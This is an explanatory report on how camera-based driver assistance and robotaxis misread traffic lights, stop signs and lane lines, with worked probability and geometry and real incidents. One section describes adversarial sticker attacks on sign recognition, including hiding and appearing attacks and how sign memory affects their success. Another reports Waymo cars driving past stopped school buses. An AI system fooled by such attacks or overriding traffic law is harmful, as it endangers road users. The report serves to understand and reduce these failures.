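# Everyday misreadings of road signs, lights and lane markings, and what they say about the risk of deliberate attack

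## How does a car read the road, and what counts as a misreading?

Many cars on sale today use a camera behind the windscreen to detect traffic signs, traffic lights and painted lane lines. Software then uses this information to show a speed limit on the dashboard, sound a warning, brake lightly or make small steering corrections. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, searched the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found that at least thirteen offered camera-based sign recognition.

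A low moon or an overgrown tree can cause these systems to make mistakes. Since 2017, security researchers have shown that people can also cause mistakes deliberately, using printed stickers and posters. Both kinds of mistake arise in the same parts of the system.

Nearly everything that follows concerns driver assistance, meaning functions that warn, brake, steer or set the speed while a human driver remains responsible. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes this as "You Drive, You Monitor". In driverless operation, which is level 4 or 5 in NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, the system drives and the human is a passenger. The distinction depends less on what the system can do than on who is responsible. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* identifies a Level 2 system, which can steer and control speed together, by its maker's statement that a human supervisor is responsible for safety.

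### From the image to the brakes

*Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), explains that cars read signs and lights mainly by camera, because these are small, depend on colour and carry symbols. Radar and lidar (ranging by laser) measure distance and shape, so they help little with reading. A speed-limit sign 200 metres away may cover only 10 by 10 pixels of the camera image, according to *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, by Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) at the chipmaker Qualcomm.

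In the detection step, a neural network draws a box around anything in each image that resembles a sign. Classification then gives each box a label, such as "speed limit 50". Some networks do both in a single pass, for speed, while others first propose regions and then label them, which is slower but tends to be more accurate.

A single image is poor evidence of a sign. Lazar and colleagues tested their detector on drives picked for their difficulty, with dense traffic, blocked views and quick changes of angle. Working frame by frame, it found 73% of the signs, and 66% of the boxes it drew held a real sign. The software therefore tracks each box from one frame to the next, so that it can treat many sightings as one object and drop those that appear only briefly. Tracking is hard because a sign moves slowly in the image at first, then grows and moves outwards faster as the car approaches.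 Standard trackers assume steady motion, and on these drives they lost signs that the detector had found. A tracker that also modelled acceleration, and the rate at which acceleration changes, recovered some of the signs that single frames had missed. It found 74% of the signs, and 71% of its boxes were right. Across a much larger collection of drives from more than 60 countries, the whole pipeline missed 0.49% of signs, but that is a supplier's result on its own data, and the system had lidar, which many cars lack.

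The car must then decide whether the sign applies to it, something a human driver usually does without noticing. Lazar and colleagues use a chain of filters. Their system uses lane geometry from a map to rule out signs too far from the drivable road. It defers signs more than 100 metres away, since a car travelling at 30 metres per second still has about 3.3 seconds before reaching them. It also discards the backs of signs. A final classifier checks whether the sign's content fits the car's path, for instance whether a limit covers only one lane. Zhao and colleagues' list of open challenges includes linking a sign to its lane, stretch of road and legal meaning, and choosing which of several visible traffic lights governs the car.

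A car can also check what its cameras see against a map. *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a chapter of Tesla's Model S manual, describes a function that combines the forward cameras with GPS and map data. Tesla warns that even the newest map lacks some lights and stop signs, so the function relies heavily on the cameras. Wang and colleagues found no mention of any source except the camera for twelve of the thirteen brands with sign recognition, so many makers may not use a map for signs at all. When a car uses both, the camera and the map can disagree about the speed limit, and the designers need a rule for which one to follow.

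This is the first step the driver can notice. The new speed limit appears on the dashboard. In the three cars that Wang and colleagues tested for timing, it appeared when the car was halfway past the sign, which is sensible because the limit begins there. A stop sign has to show up earlier. Tesla's function marks the planned stopping point with a red line on the display and slows the car. In the version the manual describes, it also slows the car for green lights and stops it unless the driver presses the accelerator or follows another car through.

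A car processes lane lines in fewer steps, usually with no symbol to interpret. The camera detects the paint by its contrast with the road surface, the software fits a curve to it, and the steering follows the curve. An error can therefore affect the steering quickly.

### Three ways to get it wrong

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021), a paper on how to argue that an automated car is safe, defines a misperception as any frame in which the system's output differs from the correct output for that image. The correct output depends on the perception task. If a car reports the speed limit from a neighbouring road's sign, that is correct when the task is to name every sign in view, but an error when the task is to state the limit for the road the car is on. The second task is the one that matters to a driver, so "misreading" here means any case in which the car's account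 of a sign, light or lane line differs from what applies to the car on that road.

Misreadings come in three kinds.

- **False detection:** the car reports a sign, light or line that is not there. In July 2021 a Tesla owner filmed his car as it took the moon for a yellow traffic light and, he said, kept wanting to slow down. The case is the AI Incident Database's *Incident 145*. Braking of this sort, with no reason for it on the road, goes by the name of phantom braking.
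- **Missed detection:** the car fails to report something that is there. A tree grows over a stop sign, or a lorry stands in front of it. Tesla tells owners that the car may ignore a junction for exactly these reasons, and that a driver who can see a sign should never assume the car can see it too.
- **Wrongly applied sign:** the sign is real and the car reads it correctly, but it governs some other lane or road. A car on a highway picks up the lower limit of the frontage road, the local road that runs alongside.

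A sharper camera should reduce the first two kinds. It may not reduce the third and could increase it, since a camera that sees further also detects more signs meant for other roads. The categories can overlap. For example, a car that reads a 30 sign as an 80 has missed one sign and reported another that does not exist.

Most misreadings need not hurt anybody. Salay and colleagues distinguish hazardous errors from benign ones by the situation in which they occur. Failing to detect a distant vehicle may be harmless, but the same error at close range can cause a crash.

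### Errors that somebody causes on purpose

An adversarial attack is a change to the scene designed to make the perception system misread it. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classes such attacks as "evasion" and uses the term "adversarial example" for the altered input, which is changed, often very slightly, so that the model gives the answer the attacker wants while a human still sees the original. The best-known case on the road is a set of black and white stickers on a sign. Wang and colleagues distinguish hiding attacks, which cause a missed detection by making a real sign undetectable, from appearing attacks, which cause a false detection by making the car report a sign that does not exist.

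The definition of a deliberate attack includes both the intent and the target. A teenager who steals a stop sign has tampered with the road, but the theft doesn't meet this definition, because it removes the sign for human drivers too and he is unlikely to have been thinking about neural networks.

An attack and a natural error, meaning one that nobody set out to cause, may look much alike in the camera image, but they arise differently. A natural error occurs wherever the light, the weather and the road layout happen to produce it, so in principle one can count such errors per sign or per kilometre. An attacker chooses the place and the moment, and can pick the junction where a mistake does most damage. Security researchers often go further and assume a worst-case attacker, who always finds the most damaging change available. According to NIST, attacks that assume full knowledge of the system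 rest on very strong assumptions, and researchers study them mainly to test systems against the worst case. NIST considers attacks by people with little or no such knowledge more practical.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) makes this division official. The international standard covers hazards that arise when a system falls short without any fault in its parts. It includes foreseeable misuse by drivers but excludes cybersecurity threats, so it applies to a stop sign covered by ivy but presumably not to one altered with a hostile sticker.

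### Sign memory

Once many cars have detected a sign, they treat it as in force until they have passed it, even if the camera loses sight of it. Wang and colleagues found this in three of the four production cars they tested. They call it spatial memorization; this report calls it "sign memory". It is good design, because a stop sign should still apply when a lorry blocks the view for two seconds. But it affects missed signs and false detections very differently.

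Suppose a car stores a sign in memory after detecting it in just one frame, and suppose errors in different frames are independent. If each frame has a probability p of producing a false sign, the car reports at least one false sign over n frames with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and n at 20, that is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The car misses a real sign only if it fails to detect it in every frame. If it fails in each frame with probability q, the chance of missing the sign is qⁿ.

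| Error rate in each frame | Car reports a false sign within 20 frames | Car misses a real sign in all 20 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 1 in 10⁴⁰ |
| 10% | 88% | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 50% | almost certain | about 1 in a million |
| 90% | almost certain | 12% |

Even a camera that overlooks a sign nine times out of ten will usually catch it once, and once is enough.

The same calculation applies to attacks. Wang and colleagues calculate the number of chances a car gets to read a sign as d/(vt), where d is the distance over which it can detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to commit a sign to memory. At 30 mph over 30 metres, a car gets about two chances if it needs a full second and about 45 if it needs a twentieth of a second. With five chances and an attack that works half the time on each, an appearing attack succeeds in 97% of approaches because it needs to work only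 once, while a hiding attack succeeds in 3% because it must work every time. An average over frames doesn't show this difference. If an attack always works in one half of the approach and never in the other, its average is 50%, but it always succeeds as an appearing attack and always fails as a hiding attack.

The 18% is not realistic for a real car. Twenty frames is one second of video at a common camera rate, so a car with that error rate would detect a nonexistent sign every five or six seconds, which drivers would not tolerate. Real systems must have far fewer false detections per frame, or wait until several frames show the same sign. Waiting is very effective against independent errors. If the car required a detection in three consecutive frames, the 18% would fall below 1 in 50,000.

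It is much less effective against the moon, which is still there in the following frames. Whatever causes a camera error in one frame usually causes it again in the next, so the errors can't be assumed to be independent. Salay and colleagues give the example of a car that misjudges the position of oncoming traffic. Errors caused by rain or snow can be treated as independent, but an error caused by the way the other car's paintwork reflects will recur in frame after frame.

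Clumped errors make false signs less likely and missed signs more likely. With the same error rate of 1% per frame, complete clumping would mean that 1% of approaches go wrong in all 20 frames and the rest have no errors. The chance of a false sign would then drop from 18% to 1%, and the chance of missing a real sign would rise from 1 in 10⁴⁰ to 1 in 100. Real roads lie somewhere between independent errors and complete clumping. For missed signs they are probably much nearer to complete clumping, because a tree that hides a sign in one frame usually hides it in the next. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle. In the simulation, raising the share of successful detections above about 75% did not reduce collisions further. The length of the longest gap in detection mattered much more.

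### How good is the evidence?

A viral video proves little more than that a misreading can happen. The evidence that a Tesla slowed down for the moon consists of a tweet and two press articles. Nobody knows how many other Teslas drove under the same moon that night without slowing down, so the video can't give a base rate, such as the number of misreadings per sign, per kilometre or per year.

Complaints to carmakers and regulators have the same gap. They also depend on a driver noticing the error, blaming the car and reporting it. Publicity can increase the number of complaints even if the cars haven't changed.

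Road tests are the best evidence of how often cars misread signs. A tester drives a known route, notes every sign and compares it with what the car displayed, which gives an error rate. However, these tests tend to cover few cars and few routes, and a software update can make the results out of date.

Regulators' crash records are large and official, but it is easy to conclude too much from them. According to a May 2026 notice in the Federal Register, companies in the United States must report crashes of cars with Level 2 systems to the regulator, NHTSA, if the outcome is serious, such as a death or a trip to hospital. The records therefore leave out a car that brakes for a billboard and then drives on. NHTSA cautions that the data do not account for how many vehicles a maker has on the road or how far they drive. Makers whose cars automatically send them data learn of more crashes and so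 report more, and NHTSA adds that reports may be incomplete or unverified. In 2026 IIHS, the American insurers' road-safety institute, was still asking NHTSA to require standard figures for miles driven.

Laboratory tests of attacks are the most carefully controlled evidence but the least useful for estimating how often attacks happen, because the researchers carry out the attacks themselves. NIST's prominent examples of real-world evasion attacks involve face recognition, phishing pages and malware, not cars. The tests on cars are also small. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons and repeated each test three times. Earlier studies of production cars tried each attack only once. Three successes out of three are compatible with any true success rate above roughly 37%, and three failures with any rate below about 63%.

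## Why do cars see traffic lights that are not there?

The best-known cases come from three videos that Tesla owners made between October 2020 and July 2021. Tesla had launched its traffic-light function in April 2020, and the dashboard display shows the lights the car detects, so owners could see the mistakes. Drivers of cars without such a display would not notice many of the same mistakes.

In the earliest video, a Model 3 faced two petrol-station flags printed with "coop" in rounded red and orange letters. Schrader (2020) reports in *Tesla Autopilot Confuses Red Text on a Flag for Stop Light* that the car's display showed traffic lights, which flickered between red and yellow as the wind moved the flags. Schrader does not mention any braking.

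In June 2021 another Model 3, using Tesla's Autopilot, followed a truck at more than 80 mph while its display showed one traffic light after another coming from the truck. The driver later explained in a second video that the truck was carrying real traffic lights, which were switched off. According to the technology site Futurism, the car never tried to brake hard.

A month later, a Tesla on a highway mistook a low, unusually yellow moon for a yellow traffic light. Futurism's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Moon for Yellow Traffic Light* reports that the display showed one yellow light after another on an empty road, and that the owner said the car kept trying to slow down. Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021) mentions a second owner with a video of the same mistake, and others whose cars had mistaken the sun for a red light.

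A 2020 Tesla displayed purple street lamps as extra green traffic lights at almost every junction, according to its owner, RNHurt, in the undated forum thread *Purple Streetlights Are Seen As Green Traffic Lights*. The lamps were LEDs whose coating had failed. The coating turns the LED's blue light white, and without it the lamps look purple. The owner didn't know whether the car would act on the false green lights.

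The Shanghai news outlet 上观新闻, in *我曾信任系统,直到它操控着车撞向石墩* (2025), interviewed a professional tester whose car braked sharply at 90 km/h on an elevated road in China. The system had mistaken a "slow" sign for a red light, because the sign had lost most of its lettering and only a ring of flashing red lamps was left. The tester had guessed this might happen and already had his foot over the accelerator, so he overrode the braking almost at once. An ordinary driver would probably have been slower.

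Strong light can also make a vehicle misread a real signal. A complaint to NHTSA (2026) describes a Tesla that braked abruptly during a left turn on a green arrow, and the owner suspected that sunlight on the signal was the cause. In Tallinn in October 2026, a delivery robot ran a red light in an incident that injured nine bus passengers, and its maker partly blamed a lit billboard behind the signal, according to IT之家's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026).

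### Why the moon looks like a signal

The moon looks as wide as a common traffic signal lens about 33 metres away. The moon is about 3,474 km across and 384,400 km away, so it spans an angle of about 0.0090 radians, or 0.52 degrees. The lens is 30 cm wide, so it spans the same angle at a distance of 0.30/0.0090 metres. Both discs would be about 30 pixels wide on a camera that puts 10 pixels across a 60 cm sign at 200 metres.

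The moon's low position matters because it affects both colour and apparent height. Near the horizon, moonlight passes through more air, which scatters away the blue and leaves the disc yellow. A low moon also appears at a plausible height for a traffic light. If a signal hangs 5 metres above the road and the camera is 1.4 metres up, the signal is about 6 degrees above the horizontal at a distance of 33 metres. A moon at 6 degrees would appear at the same height. At that distance, a moon at 20 degrees would correspond to a signal more than 13 metres above the road, where hardly any signals hang.

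In a single frame, a low moon can match an amber traffic light in size, colour and height, but the difference appears once the car moves.

| Distance to a real signal | Width of its lens | Angle above the horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 0.11° | 1.4° |
| 33 m | 0.52° | 6° |
| 23 m | 0.74° | 9° |
| 13 m | 1.3° | 15° |

At 30 metres per second, the car covers the last 20 metres listed in this table in two-thirds of a second. During that time the moon stays 0.52 degrees wide and 6 degrees above the horizon. Even over a kilometre of driving, parallax (the apparent shift of an object as the viewer moves) changes the moon's direction by less than a thousandth of a degree.

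The display probably shows a string of lights because the software keeps mistaking the moon for a nearby signal. If the software places a signal 33 metres ahead, the car reaches that spot in about a second. The moon is still in view, so the software places another signal further on.

### Checks that would reject the moon, and what they cost

A car can estimate how soon it will reach a light from how fast the light grows in the image, even if the size of the lens is unknown. A lens of width L at distance D fills an angle of about θ = L/D. If the car approaches at speed v, that angle grows at a rate of Lv/D². Dividing the angle by its growth rate gives D/v, the time to arrival. At 30 metres per second, this is 1.1 seconds for a signal 33 metres away and practically infinite for the moon.

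But growth is hard to measure at long range, where the car has to decide whether to stop. Stopping from 30 metres per second with moderate braking of 3 metres per second squared takes 150 metres. In the second before the car reaches that distance, the image of a real lens grows from about 5.6 to 6.7 pixels on the camera described above. Software that required clear growth would brake late for real red lights. It would also have to drop the rule at low speed, since the image does not grow while the car waits in front of the light.

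Parallax is easier to measure, because a real signal climbs about 13 pixels up the image in that same second. But a bump that tilts the car by a quarter of a degree shifts the whole image by about as much, so the software has to correct for the car's own motion first. If it corrects badly, it may reject a real signal on a rough road.

A simple height limit would filter out a high moon but not a low one, and it would also reject real signals on hills. At the top of a 5% slope 100 metres long, a signal stands 5 metres higher than it would on flat ground. Using stored signal heights solves this where someone has already recorded them. *Getting the green light in Austin* (2016), from Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, explains that before the project's cars drove themselves in a new city, people drove the streets to build a map that included the height of the signals.

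A map of junctions is the most powerful check against mistaking the moon for a traffic light on a highway, because it shows no signal there. *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection* (Fairfield and Urmson, 2011) used a map to predict where each light should appear, which improved detection of the light's state. But a car that relies on a map can miss a real signal where the map is wrong. *aUToLights* (2023), which describes a multi-camera detection system, lists three problems: new lights missing from the map, large errors in mapped positions and errors in the car's estimate of its own position. Roadworks also add signals that maps are unlikely to include, and Tesla says its cars may or may not stop for temporary lights.

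The software could also look for the dark box around the lens, which the moon and the flags both lack, but the box is hard to see against a night sky. Its orientation also varies. Most signals in Waymo's home town of Mountain View were vertical, but most in Austin were horizontal, so the team had to collect more examples. A detector that accepted only upright boxes would have missed most of Austin's lights.

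According to *aUToLights*, a common precaution is to accept a traffic light only after detecting it in several consecutive frames. This might have removed some of the flickering false lights caused by the flags, but not the steady one caused by the moon.

These drawbacks mainly affect distant, hidden or unmapped signals, whereas the moon looks like a signal 33 metres away. At highway speed, a real signal at that distance should appear to grow by 10% in a tenth of a second. The moon would not, so a very short delay would have been enough to reject it. The 2021 software therefore seems to have made the error more because it lacked this check, or gave it too little weight, than because the optical problem was hard.

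### Real lights that do not apply

The truck case is different because the detector correctly identified the objects on the truck as traffic lights. The software then wrongly treated them as signals for the road.

A sharper camera would not help, and neither would looking for the dark box, since these lights had one. Checking whether the lights grow and shift against the background as the car moves would help somewhat, because lights on a truck travelling at the car's own speed neither grow nor pass. A map would help too. A car cannot safely ignore every light on a vehicle, because American school buses carry flashing red lamps that drivers must obey, and roadworks often use signals on trailers. It cannot safely ignore lights that are switched off either, because in many US states drivers must treat a junction with a dark signal as an all-way stop. Tesla's function also slows for dark signals.

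Ordinary junctions, far more often than trucks, present a car with lights that don't apply to it. In May 2026 a Dutch driver posted a video of his Tesla braking at a clear green light while using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, Tesla's most capable driver assistance system. The road had separate signals for its two lanes, and Miami Herald's *Tesla FSD makes dangerous mistake in unfamiliar territory* suggests that the red light for the right-hand lane may have confused the system. Another Dutch owner reported a similar problem on the same stretch, between De Bilt and Utrecht.

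The opposite mistake is to obey a green light meant for somewhere else. Carscoops describes a video in which a Tesla at a railway crossing seems to follow a green traffic light in the distance and tries to cross while the gate is coming down.

According to Tesla's manual, if a traffic light is at an angle to the camera or belongs to an adjacent lane, the display shows it faded and the car does not stop for it. This filter prevents many false stops, but if the car wrongly filters out the signal for its own lane, it will not stop when that light is red.

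Other designs store the link between light and lane in a map. *Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars* (2019) tested such a system on five routes in the Brazilian city of Vitória, with a map of the relevant lights for each. Such maps contain mistakes. *Semantic Map Learning of Traffic Light to Lane Assignment* (2023) inferred which light governed which lane by comparing the speeds of passing vehicles with the changes of the lights. In one scene from a dataset by the ride-hailing company Lyft, the result contradicted the map. Two signals occupied the same spot when seen from above, and whoever labelled the map had apparently picked the wrong one, so a car following the map would have turned left on red.

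### Why designers accept false stops

Every check that removes false lights will also remove some real ones, so designers have to decide which error they would rather have. Let p be the probability that a doubtful object is a red light that applies to the car. If missing a red light does harm M and a needless stop does harm S, braking is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)S, or equivalently when

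p > S/(S + M).

If a missed red is 100 times as harmful as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the probability p that a red light is really there exceeds about 1%. At that threshold, 99 of every 100 stops for doubtful lights would be false, even though the system was working as intended.

The manual for Tesla's older traffic-light function warns that the car "may also stop at green lights". This is defensible, because a driver notices a needless stop at once and can cancel it with the accelerator, but may not notice that the car has missed a red light until it is in the junction. Business Insider mocked the moon error but also said it was arguably safer to detect too many lights than too few.

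The argument is weaker on a fast road. Tesla warns that stopping at a green light may confuse other drivers and cause a fatal collision, and the owner in the 2026 complaint reported that an SUV nearly hit the car from behind. If a missed red were only five times as harmful as a needless stop, the threshold would rise from 1% to about 17%. Traffic lights are also rare on highways, which lowers p before the camera has seen anything. A car that uses one threshold everywhere will therefore brake too readily on highways, where the moon caused trouble.

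Designers with a good map can build in the same caution without making the car react to every bright disc. *Zeus* (2020) describes a student-built car that twice won a university self-driving competition. Its software assumed that every mapped light was red, and the car drove on only when it had detected all the relevant lights as green. It also averaged over the last ten detections of each light. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly suggests that a car could treat an expected light as red if it cannot find it. In the results discussed there, most errors were missed lights rather than confusions of red and green, and they were far more common at long range. A car that follows such a rule may wait for no reason, so the Zeus team added a timer that ended the wait after 60 seconds.

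A preference for stopping doesn't protect a car against a false green. That makes the purple street lamps worrying, although nobody in the thread reported a car acting on them. Zeus would have ignored a stray green lamp away from the mapped signals, and Tesla's older function would usually have waited for the driver to confirm. FSD handles junctions without asking for confirmation each time, so it depends more on reading the right light. NHTSA has been investigating FSD since October 2025 over cases that include running red lights (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025).

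### Have the old faults gone?

Tesla used a software update to fix one early error, in which a car mistook a fast-food sign for a stop sign. There seems to be no equally clear record of a fix for the errors involving the moon, the truck or the flags. US regulators closed an investigation into unexpected braking in nearly 695,000 Teslas after reports fell sharply following software updates, according to OECD's *US Regulators Close Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation After AI Software Updates* (2026). The drop is encouraging, but the investigation was not specifically about traffic lights.

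Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of safety evidence for European regulators, describes the newer FSD software as a neural network that learns to imitate good human driving. People don't brake for the moon, so a system trained on their driving may have stopped doing so without anyone writing a specific check for it. Training is less likely to have fixed the same error for a truck carrying traffic lights, because the examples may never have included one.

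*Article 39* also gives results from repeated drives on difficult routes in six European cities between June and November 2025. In 34,024 encounters with traffic lights, the safety driver had to take over 846 times, or about once in 40. Tesla reports no safety-critical events among them. The count combines every cause, from needless stops at green lights to red lights the car was about to run, so it gives no separate rate for false lights.

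## Why do cars stop for stop signs that do not apply to them?

In April 2021 a Tesla owner, Andy Weedman, worked out why his Model 3 kept braking hard on a stretch of road with no stop sign. After a few drives he noticed a billboard that showed a giant police officer and a stop sign, reminding drivers to stop for school buses. In his follow-up video, according to Futurism, the car slowed on Autopilot from 35 mph to a complete stop in the middle of the road.

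This billboard carried an accurate picture of a stop sign, whereas the moon only resembles a traffic light, so a sharper camera would only have helped the car recognise the picture sooner. Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot* calls it impressive that the car recognised the picture at all, since the billboard was unlit.

Burger King's sign was a much poorer likeness, since it was roundish, with red lettering and no corners. In June 2020 the company released an advert in which a Tesla on Autopilot slowed down for the sign outside one of its restaurants, and offered a free Whopper to any owner who could document the same thing. The Next Web's *Burger King is exposing a Tesla Autopilot bug with its irresponsible burger giveaway* (2020) expresses some doubt about the advert, but notes other reports of Teslas slowing unexpectedly and a warning in Tesla's release notes that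 the new function might confuse stop signs with things that look like them. OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign, Prompting Safety Concerns* lists no harm from the error. This appears to be the fast-food mistake that Tesla later fixed.

Both errors are false detections, but the one caused by the logo is easier to fix. Engineers can train the software on pictures of restaurant signs until it distinguishes them from octagons. To ignore the octagon on the billboard, the software has to take account of what surrounds it.

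Advertising still causes this kind of problem. Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad* relays John McDermid's account of a driverless car that braked hard for life-size people in a film advert on the side of a bus. McDermid advises the British government on autonomous vehicles. A truck loaded with stop signs should pose the same problem as the truck loaded with traffic lights, though there seems to be no well-documented case of a car braking for such a truck.

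Drivers can also find it harder to override a stop for a false stop sign than a stop at a green light. According to Tesla's manual, a driver approaching a green light can briefly press the accelerator to continue through the junction. At a stop sign, the car ignores that press until it has stopped, because Tesla designed it never to pass a stop sign without stopping. A driver who wants to keep moving past a stop sign on a billboard therefore has to take over.

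### Judging distance from size

A car has to decide where to stop as well as whether to stop, and a single camera image does not contain distance directly. If the software knows how wide a sign really is, it can calculate the distance:

distance = focal length × real width / width in the image

The camera in the earlier examples has a focal length of about 3,300 pixels. A common American stop sign is 30 inches (0.76 metres) wide, so one that is 50 pixels wide in the image is 3,300 × 0.76 / 50, or about 50 metres, away. A larger sign further away can also be 50 pixels wide, so the estimate is only as accurate as the assumed width.

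In August 2022 a Tesla owner who posts as Cowcumber noticed that their car, which was running a test version of FSD, stopped far too early at certain motorway exits. The stop signs there looked large, so Cowcumber measured them. The Drive's *Teslas Can Be Tricked Into Stopping Too Early by Bigger Stop Signs* reports that the signs were just over 48 inches wide, against 30 inches in the owner's neighbourhood. Cowcumber wondered whether the car was treating a sign 60% larger as 60% closer. Software that assumes a 30-inch sign would actually estimate 30/48 of the true distance, which is 37.5% too close.

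| True distance to a 48-inch sign | Distance if the software assumes 30 inches | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 50 m | 30 m |
| 40 m | 25 m | 15 m |
| 16 m | 10 m | 6 m |
| 8 m | 5 m | 3 m |

How early the car stops depends on when the software fixes its estimate of the sign's position. If it estimates the position only once, from 80 metres away, the car stops 30 metres short. If it keeps recalculating, the error shrinks as the car approaches, and a car programmed to stop 5 metres from the sign would stop 8 metres from it. In a video by another owner, Omar Qazi, the display showed a large stop sign between two parked cars, several feet before the junction, which looks more like the smaller error. Either way, the car initially brakes too hard, since stopping in 50 metres instead of 80 takes 1.6 times the deceleration. Cowcumber had to cancel FSD to avoid being hit from behind, according to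 Autoblog (2022).

The measurements don't prove that sign size was the cause. Motorway exits also differ from neighbourhood streets in speed, width and layout, and nobody swapped the signs at one junction to see whether the stopping point moved. Some owners argued that size should not matter because the car locates signs by timing. In principle, software can work out the time to arrival without knowing a sign's size. But Qazi's experience suggests that size does matter. He told his viewers that the car used to stop too early on a street with giant stop signs, and Autoblog reports that after several updates this happened less often but still occurred in neighbourhoods with large signs.

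The same formula may help explain the billboard. Suppose its printed stop sign was 2.4 metres wide and 100 metres away. Software that assumed the sign was standard size would place it 32 metres ahead, on a stretch of road with nothing to stop for.

Measuring growth as well would expose the mistake. Unlike the moon, a billboard appears to grow as the car approaches, but at the rate of an object 100 metres away. Putting 100 metres into the formula gives a width of 2.4 metres, and American stop signs are not made that large. The oversized signs at motorway exits would come out at 1.2 metres and pass the check. The check would work badly at long range, where growth is hard to measure, but a car travelling at 35 mph does not need to decide that early, because it can stop in about 40 metres with moderate braking.

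Software that assumes a fixed width for stop signs makes a worse error with small ones. The stop signs on the arms of American school buses are typically 18 inches wide, as are many of the paddles that road workers hold. If the software assumed 30 inches, it would estimate that a bus's sign 30 metres away was 50 metres away, and the car would brake too late.

### The T-shirt

In 2024 Jason Carr, who makes videos about electric bikes in Arizona, wore a T-shirt printed with a stop sign in front of Waymo's driverless cars, and they stopped. In the first video he stepped out from behind parked cars, and some viewers objected that the cars had stopped for a pedestrian who seemed about to cross. Carr then stood on the pavement instead, and Mulach reports in CarExpert that the cars stopped in three of four further tests.

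With only four tests, three stops are compatible with a true stopping rate anywhere between about 20% and 99%. Carr also seems not to have tried standing in the same place in a plain shirt for comparison.

Two details suggest that the cars were responding to the shirt and not just to Carr. According to Mulach, a stopped car drove on when Carr walked away, but also when he stayed and hid the shirt. Carscoops adds that the cars stopped less consistently at night and suggests that the shirt reflected less light than a real sign. Waymo's cars have lidar, which detects a person about as well in the dark as by day, so a car that stopped only for Carr should have stopped about as consistently at night.

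Carr thought the cars mistook him for a road worker holding a stop sign. This would explain why they waited. At an ordinary stop sign, a car stops and then drives on when the way is clear, but at a road worker's sign it waits until the worker turns or lowers the sign. Waymo did not immediately answer Carscoops' questions, so his theory is a good guess but unconfirmed.

If Carr was right, the cars made a sensible decision with poor information. Nearly everyone who stands beside a road with a stop sign in front of their chest is directing traffic. As with doubtful red lights, stopping is the better choice even if there is only a small chance that the sign is genuine. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* records no injury or damage from the stops.

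### Signs on buses and in people's hands

A car that ignored every stop sign not on a post would not stop for the billboard or the T-shirt, but it would be dangerous because some valid stop signs are mounted elsewhere. In 2020 Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, gave a talk on the many forms a stop sign can take. Roboflow (2020), a computer-vision company, describes his examples, which included signs on unusual mounts, signs that did not require a stop, and signs that were active only some of the time because they were attached to a school bus, a swinging gate or a worker on the road.

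| Where the stop sign is | Must the car stop? | When may it go? |
|---|---|---|
| On a post at a junction | Yes | After stopping, once the way is clear |
| On a school bus's extended arm | Usually, in both directions | When the bus folds the arm in and turns off its red lights |
| In the hand of a road worker or crossing guard | Yes, if it faces the car | When the person turns or lowers it |
| On a billboard, a T-shirt or a truck's load | No | No stop needed |

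Even the row for school buses is incomplete. In Texas, as in many states, a driver coming the other way need not stop if a physical barrier or median separates the two directions. The car therefore has to identify the stop sign, the bus, the position of the arm and the layout of the road to tell whether the sign applies.

Ignoring only billboards is safer than ignoring people and vehicles, but it could still make a car miss a real stop sign. Jalopnik points out that a real sign can stand in front of a billboard and look on camera like part of the advert. A size check would help here, because the real sign would measure its normal width. It would help less with the T-shirt, whose printed sign is not much smaller than a road worker's stop paddle.

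A car could also use a map to rule out the billboard, since the map shows no stop sign there. But a map can't include the stop sign held by a crossing guard who stands at a school gate for half an hour, or the one on a school bus that stops at a different house every minute. A car that obeyed only mapped signs would drive past both. Tesla's caveat about temporary lights also covers temporary stop signs.

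The remaining option is to train the software on many more examples of each setting. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* describes how Tesla did this for signs half hidden by leaves. Engineers noticed that the software's boxes around these signs flickered, so they trained a rough detector for them and sent it to customers' cars, which returned tens of thousands of similar images. Flicker would not reveal a billboard, because the software detects it steadily. Tesla could instead look for places where drivers repeatedly override a stop. That would soon find Weedman's billboard, but it could miss a man in a stop-sign T-shirt, who might never appear in the same place twice.

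### Driving past school buses

Failing to obey a stop sign that does apply is the more serious error, and Waymo's driverless cars have made it repeatedly. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out while children were getting off. NHTSA considered it very likely that similar incidents had happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

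Waymo attributed the problem to a software change rather than poor sign recognition. According to its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars were stopping or had already stopped for the bus, but then set off again too soon. Waymo had programmed them not to block buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, the software sometimes classed a waiting car as being in the bus's way, and the car drove past the bus to clear its path. Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles and reported no collisions.

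The company knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025. At two million miles a week, that is about one citation for every 1.2 million miles. This rate is a poor measure of the risk at a bus stop, because most of those miles were nowhere near a loading school bus and a violation may go unrecorded if the bus has no camera.

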